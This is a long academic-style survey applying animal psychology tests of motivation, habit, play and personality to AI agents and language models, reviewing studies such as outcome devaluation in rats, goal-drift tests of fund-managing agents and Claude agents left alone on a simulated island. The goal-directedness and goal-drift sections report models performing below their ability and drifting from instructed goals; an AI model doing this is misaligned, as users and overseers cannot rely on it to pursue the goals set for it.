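Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, replies that explaining how a cause works does not stop it from being a cause. He uses an account of causation on which one thing causes another if changing the first is an effective way to change the second. Making an animal thirsty changes how much it drinks, so thirst is a cause of drinking, whatever computations underlie the thirst. He argues that if lower-level explanations did rule out higher-level ones, the computations would not be causes either, because brain cells carry them out, and the same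 reasoning would apply at every level down to subatomic particles.

He also objects that the need for competence groups together things as different as a student choosing a degree and a rat exploring a maze. He compares it to air. Chemists can say much less about air, which is a mixture, than about water, which is one substance.

Scarantino seems right about causation, and his comparison with air fits the machine evidence well. Kutscher and colleagues trace their competency algorithms to the same 1959 idea that gave rise to the human "need" for competence. Yet within that family, DIAYN's left and right turns varied about as much as those of real flies, while those of another algorithm that also rewards distinguishable skills did not. We can predict an agent's behaviour from its algorithm but not from the label the algorithms share, which is Murayama and Jach's case for looking inside the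 black box.

Scarantino's standard requires changing a language model's motivation itself. Adding a sentence changes the text, which may affect ratings, choices and effort by separate routes. The present evidence therefore indicates that the models' answers resemble those of motivated people, but not yet that a common state links causes to effects as hunger does.

An experiment closer to the original meaning of "motivation" would test for satiation. One copy of a model could write 50 poems in a session and then choose between writing another poem and writing a piece of code, while a second copy makes the same choice after writing 50 pieces of code. If each copy switched tasks, then chose its original task again after a spell of other work, the same offer would have produced different responses at different times. As a control, a third copy would only read that it had written 50 poems before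 choosing.

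## Goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists call an action goal-directed when the subject chooses it for the outcome it expects. For example, if a model had just written fifty poems and then chose to write code, its choice would depend on how much another poem was worth to it at that moment. An action is habitual when it is triggered by a cue that was present when the action used to earn a reward, whatever the outcome is worth now. Someone who sets out for the shops on a Sunday and finds herself driving to work has acted out of habit.

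A rat pressing a lever for food looks the same whether the behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. To tell which it is, experimenters have to change how much the rat values the food or whether pressing the lever produces it.

### Making the outcome worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then paired the pellets, without the lever present, with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats developed an aversion to the pellets. When they returned the lever, pressing it delivered nothing, and these rats pressed it less than comparison rats without the aversion. This procedure is called outcome devaluation.

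The test has to take place without pellets, because if each press still delivered one, even a rat acting out of habit could learn from the unpleasant taste to press less. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

*Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of research on decision-making, reports that extensively trained animals often fail the devaluation test and keep performing the action after the food is devalued. Devaluation also tends to have less effect when food becomes available only after a certain time than when pressing faster earns food faster.

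An action can also outlast its original cause without being a habit. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes trial-and-error agents with an adjustable setting that produces disorder-like behaviour, such as keeping far from threats. After the researchers removed the setting, some agents kept behaving the same way. Their caution still earned enough reward that they never returned to the places where they would have found it unnecessary. These agents had no evidence that anything had changed, whereas the rats had stopped eating the pellets before the test began. A devaluation experiment therefore needs a separate check that the subject has registered the loss of value.

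### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the food as valuable as before but makes the action useless. Suppose food arrives in 5% of the seconds in which a rat presses a lever and never at other times. The experimenter then adds free food in 5% of the seconds without a press. Food still follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that presses to get food should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on.

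When this test is run on a machine, the experimenter should add a small penalty for each press, to stand in for the effort a rat makes. In the policy-gradient rule described earlier, the average change in a preference is proportional to the difference between the reward after the action and the reward without it. Without the penalty, free food reduces this difference to zero, so an agent that already presses 90% of the time will on average go on pressing 90% of the time. That would not show habit, because even an agent that understood the new arrangement perfectly would have no reason to stop.

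### Beliefs and desires

The two tests correspond to desire and belief in an ordinary explanation of behaviour. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat that ignores a lever may not want food, or may not think that the lever brings any. Devaluation changes only the rat's desire for the food, while contingency degradation changes only its belief about the lever.

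In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson made passing both tests the standard for crediting animals with beliefs and desires. They argued that an action should be explained this way only if experiments show that it depends on both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no hypothesis about an animal's mind can be tested in isolation, and that the tests take too little account of the animal's evolution and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accept that one failed test is not decisive, and give an example. A researcher might train hungry rats to work for sugar water, make them thirsty instead, and find that they work just as hard. But the rats' behaviour changes if they have previously had the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the rats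 may be acting on a desire that the researcher has not changed.

Allen and Bekoff also argued that failing a harsher test, the omission schedule, need not count against an animal. In this test, food comes only if the animal holds back. Chicks in one experiment kept approaching a food bowl even though approaching was the wrong response. They still got food about 30% of the time, which Allen and Bekoff suggested was enough to maintain a belief that approaching works.

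Heyes and Dickinson answer with the example of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. When each peck began to cancel the food, the pecking died away. Because the pigeon was no longer pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had been acting on a belief that pecking brings food, the food it got for not pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, this food brought the pecking back. They add that evolution makes even unthinking behaviour look rational in natural conditions, so researchers have to test animals in conditions where the usual relations no longer hold.

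In their view, people explain behaviour by beliefs and desires so readily that the hard part is saying when to stop.

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons for acting without having full human concepts. She says these reasons can apply only in one setting, such as a social one, as long as the animal can make mistakes and its reasons cohere to some degree.

A program can pass both tests with only a short table recording that the lever brings food and that food is worth 1.0, provided the experimenter's changes reach the table. This exposes a weakness in the standard. Either beliefs and desires require very little, or a system can pass the tests without having them. The tests seem better at ruling out explanations based on beliefs and desires than at establishing them. Passing would still show that a machine's actions depend on outcomes as a rat's do, which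 is more than a resemblance.

### Stored and recomputed values

Suppose pressing a lever delivers food worth 1.0 and pulling a chain delivers sugar worth 0.8. Two agents both learn to press the lever. One learns a value for each action and stores only those two numbers. The other learns which action leads to which outcome and what each outcome is worth, then calculates each action's value when it has to choose. Engineers call the first agent model-free and the second model-based.

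The experimenter now gives both agents food away from the lever and makes the food worthless. In a test without feedback, the model-free agent still presses the lever, because nothing has changed its stored value of 1.0 for the lever. The model-based agent recalculates the lever's value as 0 and pulls the chain.

Feedback would soon hide this difference. With a learning rate of 0.2, one worthless press lowers the model-free agent's value for the lever to 0.8, equal to its value for the chain, and a second lowers it to 0.64. Over a hundred choices with feedback, both agents would pull the chain nearly every time.

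Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain why an agent might store values anyway. Looking ahead is flexible but takes a lot of computation. With four possible moves at each step, there are over a million sequences of ten moves. Stored values are quick to use, but a single change in the world can make many of them wrong.

The successor representation is a compromise. For each situation or action, the agent stores how often it expects to reach each later state, counting distant visits for less. It stores the worth of those states separately, so that

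value of an action = sum over later states of (expected visits × current worth)

In the example, the lever's entry records one visit to food and none to sugar. When food becomes worthless, the lever's value falls to 1 × 0 = 0 and the agent pulls the chain, without simulating what will happen. Carvalho and colleagues say that both planning and the successor representation can explain this kind of result. Passing a devaluation test therefore shows that an agent represents outcomes separately from their worth, but not that it plans.

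Another experiment can distinguish them. The experimenter leaves the food's value unchanged but swaps the contents of the boxes, then puts the agent directly into each box so that it sees the change. The lever now leads to sugar and the chain to food.

| Agent | Food becomes worthless | Contents of the boxes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Presses lever | Presses lever |
| Successor representation | Pulls chain | Presses lever |
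| Full model of outcomes | Pulls chain | Pulls chain |

The agent with the successor representation fails because its entry for the lever still predicts food, and only another journey from the lever to the box would correct it. A single behavioural result rarely identifies the process that produced it. For example, an agent with stored values could also pass both tests if it replayed old lever presses between the phases and updated its values from what it had since learned. It would then have recalculated before the test instead of during it.

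### Does practice produce habits?

A model-free agent is insensitive to devaluation from the start because it never stores the outcome. The rats, by contrast, responded to devaluation after moderate training but often stopped doing so after long training. Explaining this change requires at least two processes whose balance shifts with practice.

The evidence from people is less clear. Schulz and Scheuber report that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining (training far beyond what learning requires) and failed each time. These failures are evidence that repetition in a laboratory does not readily produce human habits, but they are weaker evidence about everyday habits, which may form over years. The experiments are also limited because people who hear that an outcome has lost its value may guess that the experimenter is watching for a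 change.

This matters for explaining compulsions, actions that people repeat despite unwanted consequences. Gillan and colleagues trained patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to earn several outcomes, then told them that some were now worthless. The patients had learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy volunteers had, but kept responding for the worthless outcomes more often. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome.

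On the excess-habit account, repetition has made the patients' habits strong enough to override their goals. On the goal-directed-deficit account, the patients have trouble using outcomes to guide their actions, so habit takes over by default. De Wit and colleagues think their failures favour the deficit account. On a third account, habits form because recently repeated actions are strengthened, whether or not they were rewarded.

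### A network with a default pathway

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent in which something like habit can be separated from control. It has two networks of the same size that receive the same input. One produces a default policy, and the other adjusts this policy and chooses the action. Training maximises

reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + difference between the two policies)

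The number λ sets how much simplicity matters relative to reward. The default network can store only a little, so it learns what usually works. The control network is penalised for departing from the default and departs only when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent had to go to, and it indicated one place more often than the other. The complete agent went to the rarer place when the cue indicated it. With the control network disabled, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent place. The paper compares this to the behaviour of patients with damage to the front of the brain, who tend to head for familiar destinations.

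Moskovitz and colleagues also used the Stroop task, in which the word "red" may appear in blue and the subject must either read the word or name the colour. The default network learned to attend only to the word. The two policies differed most when the agent had to name a colour that conflicted with the word. The agent's simulated reactions were also slow on these trials, as people's are.

These results connect default behaviour with frequent practice in an agent that had no human text to imitate. The researchers did not specify which network should represent the goal, but they did build in the pressure that made one network simpler. The simulations also did not test whether the agent would keep going to a destination after the reward there had lost its value, which is different from ignoring a cue about where to go.

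### What researchers have measured in language models

No one appears to have published a devaluation test of this kind on a language model. Researchers have instead studied whether models can plan, whether they stick to a goal given in their instructions, and whether their internal activity contains information about that goal.

The oldest result concerns GPT-3, a model from 2020. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which it showed signs of planning in a choice task written as text. Psychologists often look for such signs with a two-step game. Suppose a red ship usually flies to planet A and a blue ship to planet B. On a rare detour, the red ship goes to B, where the player finds treasure. A player who merely repeats rewarded choices takes the red ship again, while one who considers where each ship usually goes takes the blue one. The treasure never loses its value, so the game tests only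 whether a player can use a map of consequences. The evidence was also mixed at the time. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites an evaluation by Momennejad and colleagues with "No emergent planning" in its title. Neither result is a good guide to present models.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. Their score is

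goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong heights. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose separate tests of a model's measuring skill suggest it should be able to average 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

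Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and the ranking of the models was fairly consistent across tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

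This score mostly measures how well a model follows an instruction, adjusted for capability. Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests used on people, but their own tasks do not change an outcome's value. They also note that models have been trained towards other aims, such as keeping answers short, which may compete with the stated goal. They also recorded how often a model chose to measure a single block, but concede that this cannot separate habitual from deliberate behaviour, because a model may get stuck repeating the same output.

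Repetition is central to research on goal drift, the tendency of an agent to move away from its original goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. They told the agent to reduce the emissions of the companies in the fund, but to pursue profit first until the fund met a target. They then checked whether the agent returned to the emissions goal. If an agent without the profit phase put 80% of its available money into low-emission companies and an agent with it put in 60%, the drift score would be 0.2.

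Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep old high-emission shares than to buy new ones.

This is fairly close to devaluation, since more profit has no use once the fund has met its target. It also resembles overtraining, because more repetition made the old behaviour more persistent. But the agents had explicit instructions to sell their high-emission shares in the second phase, so the score measures compliance with those instructions. An agent that kept the shares may have lost track of the instructions, even if it would have responded to a change in the value of profit.

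Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a message of equal length that repeated one token, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' own turns with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier responses, though most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. Copying an earlier response regardless of what it achieves would be the closest thing to a habit in these studies, though it would be only an in-context change. They also tested whether some models are better at reminding themselves of the main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out the profit phase, and Claude drifted more when GPT-4o mini had, but these differences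 were usually not statistically significant.

The four models in that study are now old, and its authors advised against using the test to compare future models.

More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, as it navigated grids drawn in text. Its moves became less accurate as grids got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. These behavioural results measure capability at a task set in the prompt.

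The model always collected the key when it needed one to open a door. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. A cue that prompts a useless action looks like habit, but the researchers had not tested whether the key's value ever controlled the action. They would need to train the model to collect keys and then make the keys worthless.

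They also trained small networks, called probes, to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The better probe identified about 70% to 76% of cells correctly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. The paper concludes that many errors come from an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

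That conclusion is plausible but not secure. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid more often than the decoded one, about 87% of the time. The paper attributes this to the probe, which has to pick a single location for the agent and the goal. When the researchers altered the internal activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The probes therefore show that information about the goal is present, but how the model uses it is less clear.

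Together, these studies support the claim that language models act much like goal-directed agents when someone gives them a goal. They don't establish whether a model's actions depend on the current value of an outcome, as the rats' pressing did, and none of them shows that a model has formed a habit.

### A devaluation experiment for a machine

Telling a language model in its prompt that the food has become poisonous would mainly test comprehension, because any competent reader would then choose the sugar. Schulz and Scheuber propose starting with an agent that has learned from the consequences of its actions. One copy trains briefly to earn rewards by responding to cues, and another trains on the same task for much longer. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent about the change, and tests both copies without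 feedback.

Setting the reward to zero may not be enough to devalue an outcome. The reward in policy-gradient training need not appear in the model's input, so an agent that receives a worthless outcome without acting has nothing to learn from. One solution would be to let responses earn red or blue tokens, which the agent can accept for a reward or refuse. In the devaluation phase, the experimenter would offer red tokens outside the original task and penalize the agent for accepting them until it refused them. The refusals would confirm that the devaluation had worked, as the rats' loss of appetite for the pellets did.

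If an agent still responds for the worthless outcome, the two accounts of compulsion make different predictions about it.

| Account | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Effect of silencing the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed deficit | Responds for the worthless outcome after brief and long training alike | Impaired | Still responds for it |
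| Excess habit | Responds for it only after long training | Intact | Stops responding for it |

The predictions about training length and knowledge are easier to test, but a language model's behaviour could match the excess-habit account because its training text describes habits. A told copy, which only reads that it has practised a response thousands of times, might keep responding because people with strong habits do so in that text. Devaluation tasks are also simple enough that an agent could solve them in many ways.

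Silencing avoids the problem with text because it changes the network, not the input. Similarly, researchers can disrupt an animal's dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that helps govern habits. According to *Navigation through the complex world*, the animal's actions then remain sensitive to devaluation.

The experimenter would also have to check that silencing had not simply damaged the agent. Suppose the agent responds on 90% of trials for both a worthless outcome and a valuable one. If silencing lowers responding to 20% for the worthless outcome and 85% for the valuable one, the agent has become sensitive to value. If both fall to 50%, it has only become less reliable. Silencing an equally large but unrelated part of the network would be a further check.

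The main obstacle is identifying which pathway to silence. Schulz and Scheuber accept that the silencing test is possible only where researchers can tell an agent's habitual and goal-directed parts apart, and the difficulty of altering GPT-OSS-20B's choices suggests that this will be hard in a language model. Moskovitz and colleagues' agent is a better place to begin, because its default and control networks are separate and its training included no text about habits. Their simulation disabled the control network, whereas the devaluation experiment would silence the default network, after brief and after long training.

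If the results matched the goal-directed deficit, they would show that this deficit is enough to produce compulsive responding in that agent, without unusually strong habits. Showing that it explains obsessive-compulsive disorder would still require evidence from patients. Researchers could test whether patients respond more for worthless outcomes after longer training, and whether the patients who persist are those who know least about the outcomes.

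## Play: applying observable criteria to an agent left without a task

Biologists usually identify play by watching an animal and comparing its behaviour with a list of criteria, whereas detecting a habit takes a devaluation experiment. In *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, Burghardt (2010) restates a widely used list from his 2005 book on animal play. He wrote the list because earlier definitions were vague or covered only some kinds of play, and because people tend to see play only in animals that act like them.

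### Five criteria and a bee

In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) applied the list to bumblebees, an unlikely candidate for play. The bees could walk to food along a clear path or turn aside to an area with small wooden balls. Over 18 days, they climbed onto balls and rolled them hundreds of times.

| Burghardt's criterion | Evidence from the bees |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is not fully functional, so some of it does not contribute to current survival | Rolling a ball brought no food, and the experiment ruled out mating and clearing the path |
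| It is spontaneous, voluntary, rewarding or done for its own sake | Bees later preferred the colour of a chamber where they had rolled balls |
| It differs from the serious version, for example by being incomplete, exaggerated or awkward | The movements differed from those of feeding or mating |
| The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form | Bees rolled balls repeatedly and with variation |
| It starts when the animal is fed, healthy and free from stress | The bees had unlimited food |

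To count as play, a behaviour must meet all five criteria, each in at least one respect. Pleasure is only one way to meet the second criterion, because pleasure is hard to establish in a turtle or a fish.

Burghardt (2011), in *Defining and Recognizing Play*, says the criteria can identify play in any context or species, but several of them presuppose a living animal. A program is not alive, so its behaviour can't be judged by whether it aids survival. A program also can't be well fed, and it has no natural repertoire of serious behaviour to compare with a playful version.

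Repetition and changes of form are easier to check because they can be counted from recordings. *Adult–adult play in captive lowland gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* reports 40 play movements of 13 types, with 37 switches from one type to another. An observer could make the same kind of count for a machine without reading what it wrote about itself.

### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 agents alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent was Claude Code, an ordinary coding assistant, running the language model Claude Opus 4.7. It could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a text listing of each object's position, shape and colour, but no images. Nothing on the island gave a score.

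Every hour the researchers cleared the agent's context and restored the island to its starting state. The weights never changed, so anything the agent kept from one hour to the next was in its files, mainly a log of events and notes on what it had learned. The subject of this experiment is therefore the agent together with its files.

Earlier researchers also observed agents without assigned work. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents with persistent memory behaved consistently across models and runs. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) had to set its own tasks because its program included a step for doing so, which the island agents did not have.

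Cloos and colleagues replayed the recordings and made an ethogram, a biologist's catalogue of what an animal does. Claude Opus 4.7 then labelled each stretch of activity. Eight of the 13 agents got onto the Spire, the island's highest point, and four built towers of ten or more cubes. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, threw cubes at the ring as if playing basketball, and rolled the rock at ten cubes arranged like bowling pins. Agent 12 never stepped onto a platform and spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents rested by answering each prompt with a single full stop.

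All 13 agents started from the same state, so most of these differences must come from chance in the model's output and the history that followed. Animals can differ as much. In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, some flies avoided a small carousel while others returned to it repeatedly for long rides.

### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues propose four signatures drawn from several theories of play and give examples of each. They do not go through Burghardt's five criteria.

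Agents made up unnecessary rules. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes, then tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Agents also returned to old activities in new forms. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, agent 12 read its list of earlier pictures and made one that was not on it. There was also make-believe. Agent 10 arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and stood in the position of the hour hand at 16:00.

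The remaining signature is that agents pursue goals for their own sake, without much attachment to them. Agent 10 recorded 50 cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It had been grabbing most of the cubes back just after releasing them. It cancelled the record and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

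Nobody needed the juggling, so this looks like play. But a careful programmer would also reject an impossible result, and the agent had instructions in its notes file to correct disproven beliefs immediately. The scoring is also generous. When one agent could not fit the ring on top of the Spire, it tried two other places. The catalogue counts this as holding a goal lightly, though anyone whose plan fails at work might do the same.

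Burghardt treats only one of these signatures, varied repetition, as a separate criterion. Acting for its own sake is one way to meet another of his criteria. The emphasis on invented rules comes from writers on human games, such as Johan Huizinga and Bernard Suits. A bee can therefore meet Burghardt's standard for play without inventing any rules. An agent could also show all four signatures and still not meet that standard.

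### Do some models play more?

Cloos and colleagues also ran 13 agents on each of two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, for ten hours. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, compared the runs in sets of three, one each from Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.7, with the names removed. It picked out episodes and scored them from 0 to 100 on each signature. Over the same ten hours, Opus 4.7 agents accumulated about five times as many points as Haiku agents on every signature, and Sonnet agents fell in between.

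These totals are sums of episode scores, so a busier agent can get a higher total even if none of its episodes is more playful. Ability also affects the totals, because an agent that keeps failing to pick up cubes will make little progress at bowling. Average scores per episode would help, as would a test of how well each model builds when told to.

Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 did a much narrower range of things. Only one GPT agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern. A separate search found 682 episodes showing at least one signature, about 38 per Opus agent, 22 per Kimi agent and 15 per GPT agent. The models ran in different coding assistants, which may explain part of the difference.

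The results may also depend on having a Claude model score Claude agents. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* measured how differently models assess such behaviour in themselves and in others. Using judges from several companies, and having people score a sample of the recordings, would show how much the choice of judge affects the results.

### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, each agent had one hour in a fresh copy of the island to achieve a stated goal. Cloos and colleagues compared these agents with 13 others that used the same model but had no notes.

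| Result | Notes from 30 hours | No notes |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-cube towers | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 agents | More than half |
| Height of tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, a rule the designers had left for agents to discover. When the researchers removed every mention of this technique from agent 2's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on the other three goals did not change significantly.

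Removing a note could also help. Agent 7 had wrongly written that cubes could not be stacked reliably by placing them and should be thrown instead. Without the note, Agent 7 built taller towers. Agent 12 had recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, which helps explain why it stayed on the ground.

Six agents discovered that thrown objects pick up some of the thrower's velocity, which the designers did not know. Agent 1 threw a cube upwards while jumping, and the cube reached a height of 32.24, compared with 19.55 from a standstill. The agent suspected that its own motion was adding to the cube's speed and predicted that a throw made while falling would go lower. That throw reached 16.27. The program adds 35% of the body's velocity to the thrown object because an AI coding assistant included this when writing the island's code.

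The edits are good evidence that particular notes caused particular abilities, although they cover only three selected agents, with five runs of each version on each goal. They are much weaker evidence about play. At test, an experienced agent is a new session that reads what earlier sessions wrote, so the same notes should help whether or not they came from play. There is no comparison with an agent ordered to survey the island for 30 hours. If that agent's notes were just as useful, the learning would not have depended on play. Burghardt's criteria don't require play to teach anything, and he says researchers have confirmed few of its supposed benefits in animals.

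### What the instructions contributed

A file in each main run described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, so an agent that explored was partly doing as it was told. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more Opus agents without this file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This suggests that the description wasn't needed for variety, though the model could have acquired a similar persona in training. Five runs may also be too few to detect a moderate difference. The catalogue of 682 episodes excludes these runs, so it can't show whether the agents played make-believe as much without the description.

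The agents still received other prompts. The notes template included instructions to mark hypotheses and say what would confirm or refute them, which is close to asking for experiments. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue "doing whatever you want to do". Agents often tried to stop, and in early trials without the hourly reset they became less active and fell into idle loops after a few hours. They chose to go bowling in the limited sense that nobody told them to, though they did not decide for themselves to keep going.

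### The criteria applied to the island

| Burghardt's criterion | Island agents |
|---|---|
| Not fully functional for survival | Cannot be applied, because nothing the agents did could affect their survival |
| Spontaneous, voluntary, rewarding or done for its own sake | Partly met, because agents chose their activities but a message kept them active, and no test showed that the activities were rewarding |
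| Different from the serious version | Not shown, because nobody made the comparison |
| Repeated without being rigid | Met, most clearly by agent 12's pictures |
| Begun when fed, healthy and free from stress | Cannot be applied to an agent with no needs |

The experiment therefore does not show that the agents play by Burghardt's standard, which requires all five criteria. It does support the claim that their behaviour resembles play, and for varied repetition the resemblance is close. To show that play has the same causes in agents and animals, researchers would have to change the conditions that start or stop it in animals.

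Experimenters could fill some of the gaps fairly easily. The skill tests already have agents build towers for a goal, so these could be compared with the towers agents build when left alone. Playful building might involve detours, exaggerated height or an unfinished top. To test for reward, an experimenter could adapt the bees' coloured chambers. Agents would spend time in two worlds, only one of which has movable objects, and then choose between them with the objects removed. The agents' notes would have to leave out any praise of either world.

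Testing the effect of hunger would require an island where agents need energy to survive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents use two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and can die. If the island worked this way, making pictures would use energy. Animals stop playing when food is short, so one could check whether agents stop making pictures when energy is short and start again once they have plenty.

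### Play without the text

Cloos and colleagues argue that agents which learn about an unfamiliar world can't just be replaying memorised examples. They are right, but the extrapolation explanation doesn't require them to be. A model trained on many stories, game guides and diaries could write a plausible new diary for a curious character on an island. Here, the diary entries come with commands that move a body.

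In a forecast test, experimenters could give models from other companies the starting files and a description of the island, then ask each model to estimate how likely an agent is to take up each activity in the catalogue, from towers to juggling. Accurate forecasts would not show whether the agents were playing or continuing text. The GPT and Kimi agents had a narrow range of behaviour, so the same starting text does not lead every model to behave alike, but each model might still be continuing the text in its own way.

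The forecasts would probably miss the effect of throwing while falling, because it depended on a line of code. Discovering that effect, though, is better evidence of learning than of play. Make-believe looks more like play, but a forecaster could also predict it most easily from human writing.

An agent that had never trained on text would avoid this problem. Its reward should come only from energy, because if an intrinsic-motivation algorithm rewarded it for handling objects, handling them would be unsurprising. Researchers could train it across many islands where objects have different uses, so that trying things out when it had plenty of energy might help it later when energy ran short. If it then handled useless objects when its energy was high, varied what it did and stopped when its energy fell, most of Burghardt's criteria would apply to it much as they do to a bee.

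## Personality traits and emotional states measured by questionnaire

Researchers study personality and emotion in language models more often by giving the models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people than by observing what the models do. A personality trait, such as extraversion, is a lasting tendency to behave in certain ways, while an emotional state, such as anxiety before an exam, is temporary. A questionnaire is easy to run and usually yields a score, but the score measures a trait or state only if that trait or state caused the answers.

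### What a score assumes

The most familiar personality questionnaires cover the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). Respondents rate statements such as "I worry about things" from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5, for strong agreement. A single answer is weak evidence, because someone may just be worrying about an unpaid bill. Psychologists therefore combine many statements, called items, and look at how the answers correlate. People who say they worry also tend to say that they get stressed easily, and the usual explanation is that neuroticism causes both answers. Statisticians call a hidden common cause of this kind a factor, and they write its effect on each item as

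answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the average answer when the trait is at zero, and the loading is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as an unpaid bill.

If the errors are unrelated and every variable has the same spread, the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings. Three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. In a good Big Five questionnaire, each item has a high loading on its own trait and loadings near zero on the other four.

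Psychologists estimated these numbers from human answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving such a test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Interpreting a model's test score requires measurement invariance, meaning that the equation holds with the same intercepts, loadings and errors for people and language models. A person and a model with the same level of the trait would then give each answer with the same probability.

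Suppose that for people the item "I like to go to parties" has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.8. Someone whose extraversion is 4 will answer 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 on average. A language model might have an intercept of 4.2 and a loading of 0, because it learned in training to sound sociable. It would then average 4.2 whatever its level of extraversion, if it has one. Only the person's answer is informative about extraversion, even though the two averages match.

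Researchers sometimes accept a weaker form of invariance, which requires only equal loadings. A difference in scores between two models would then mean the same as a difference between two people, but comparing a model's average with a human average would still be a mistake.

### Agreeing with everything

A respondent can appear to have a trait even if its answers don't depend on what the statements mean. Suppose a questionnaire has two items, "I worry about things" and "I get stressed out easily", each rated from 1 to 5. A model that agrees with every statement scores 5 on both and looks very neurotic, while one that disagrees with every statement scores 1 on both and looks calm. Across a group of such models, the two items correlate perfectly, which looks like evidence of a strong common factor.

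Replacing the second item with a reversed one, "I keep my cool", exposes the problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use such pairs to separate the trait from response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale regardless of content. On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3 and the two estimates are

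trait = 3 + (answer to the normal item − answer to the reversed item) ÷ 2

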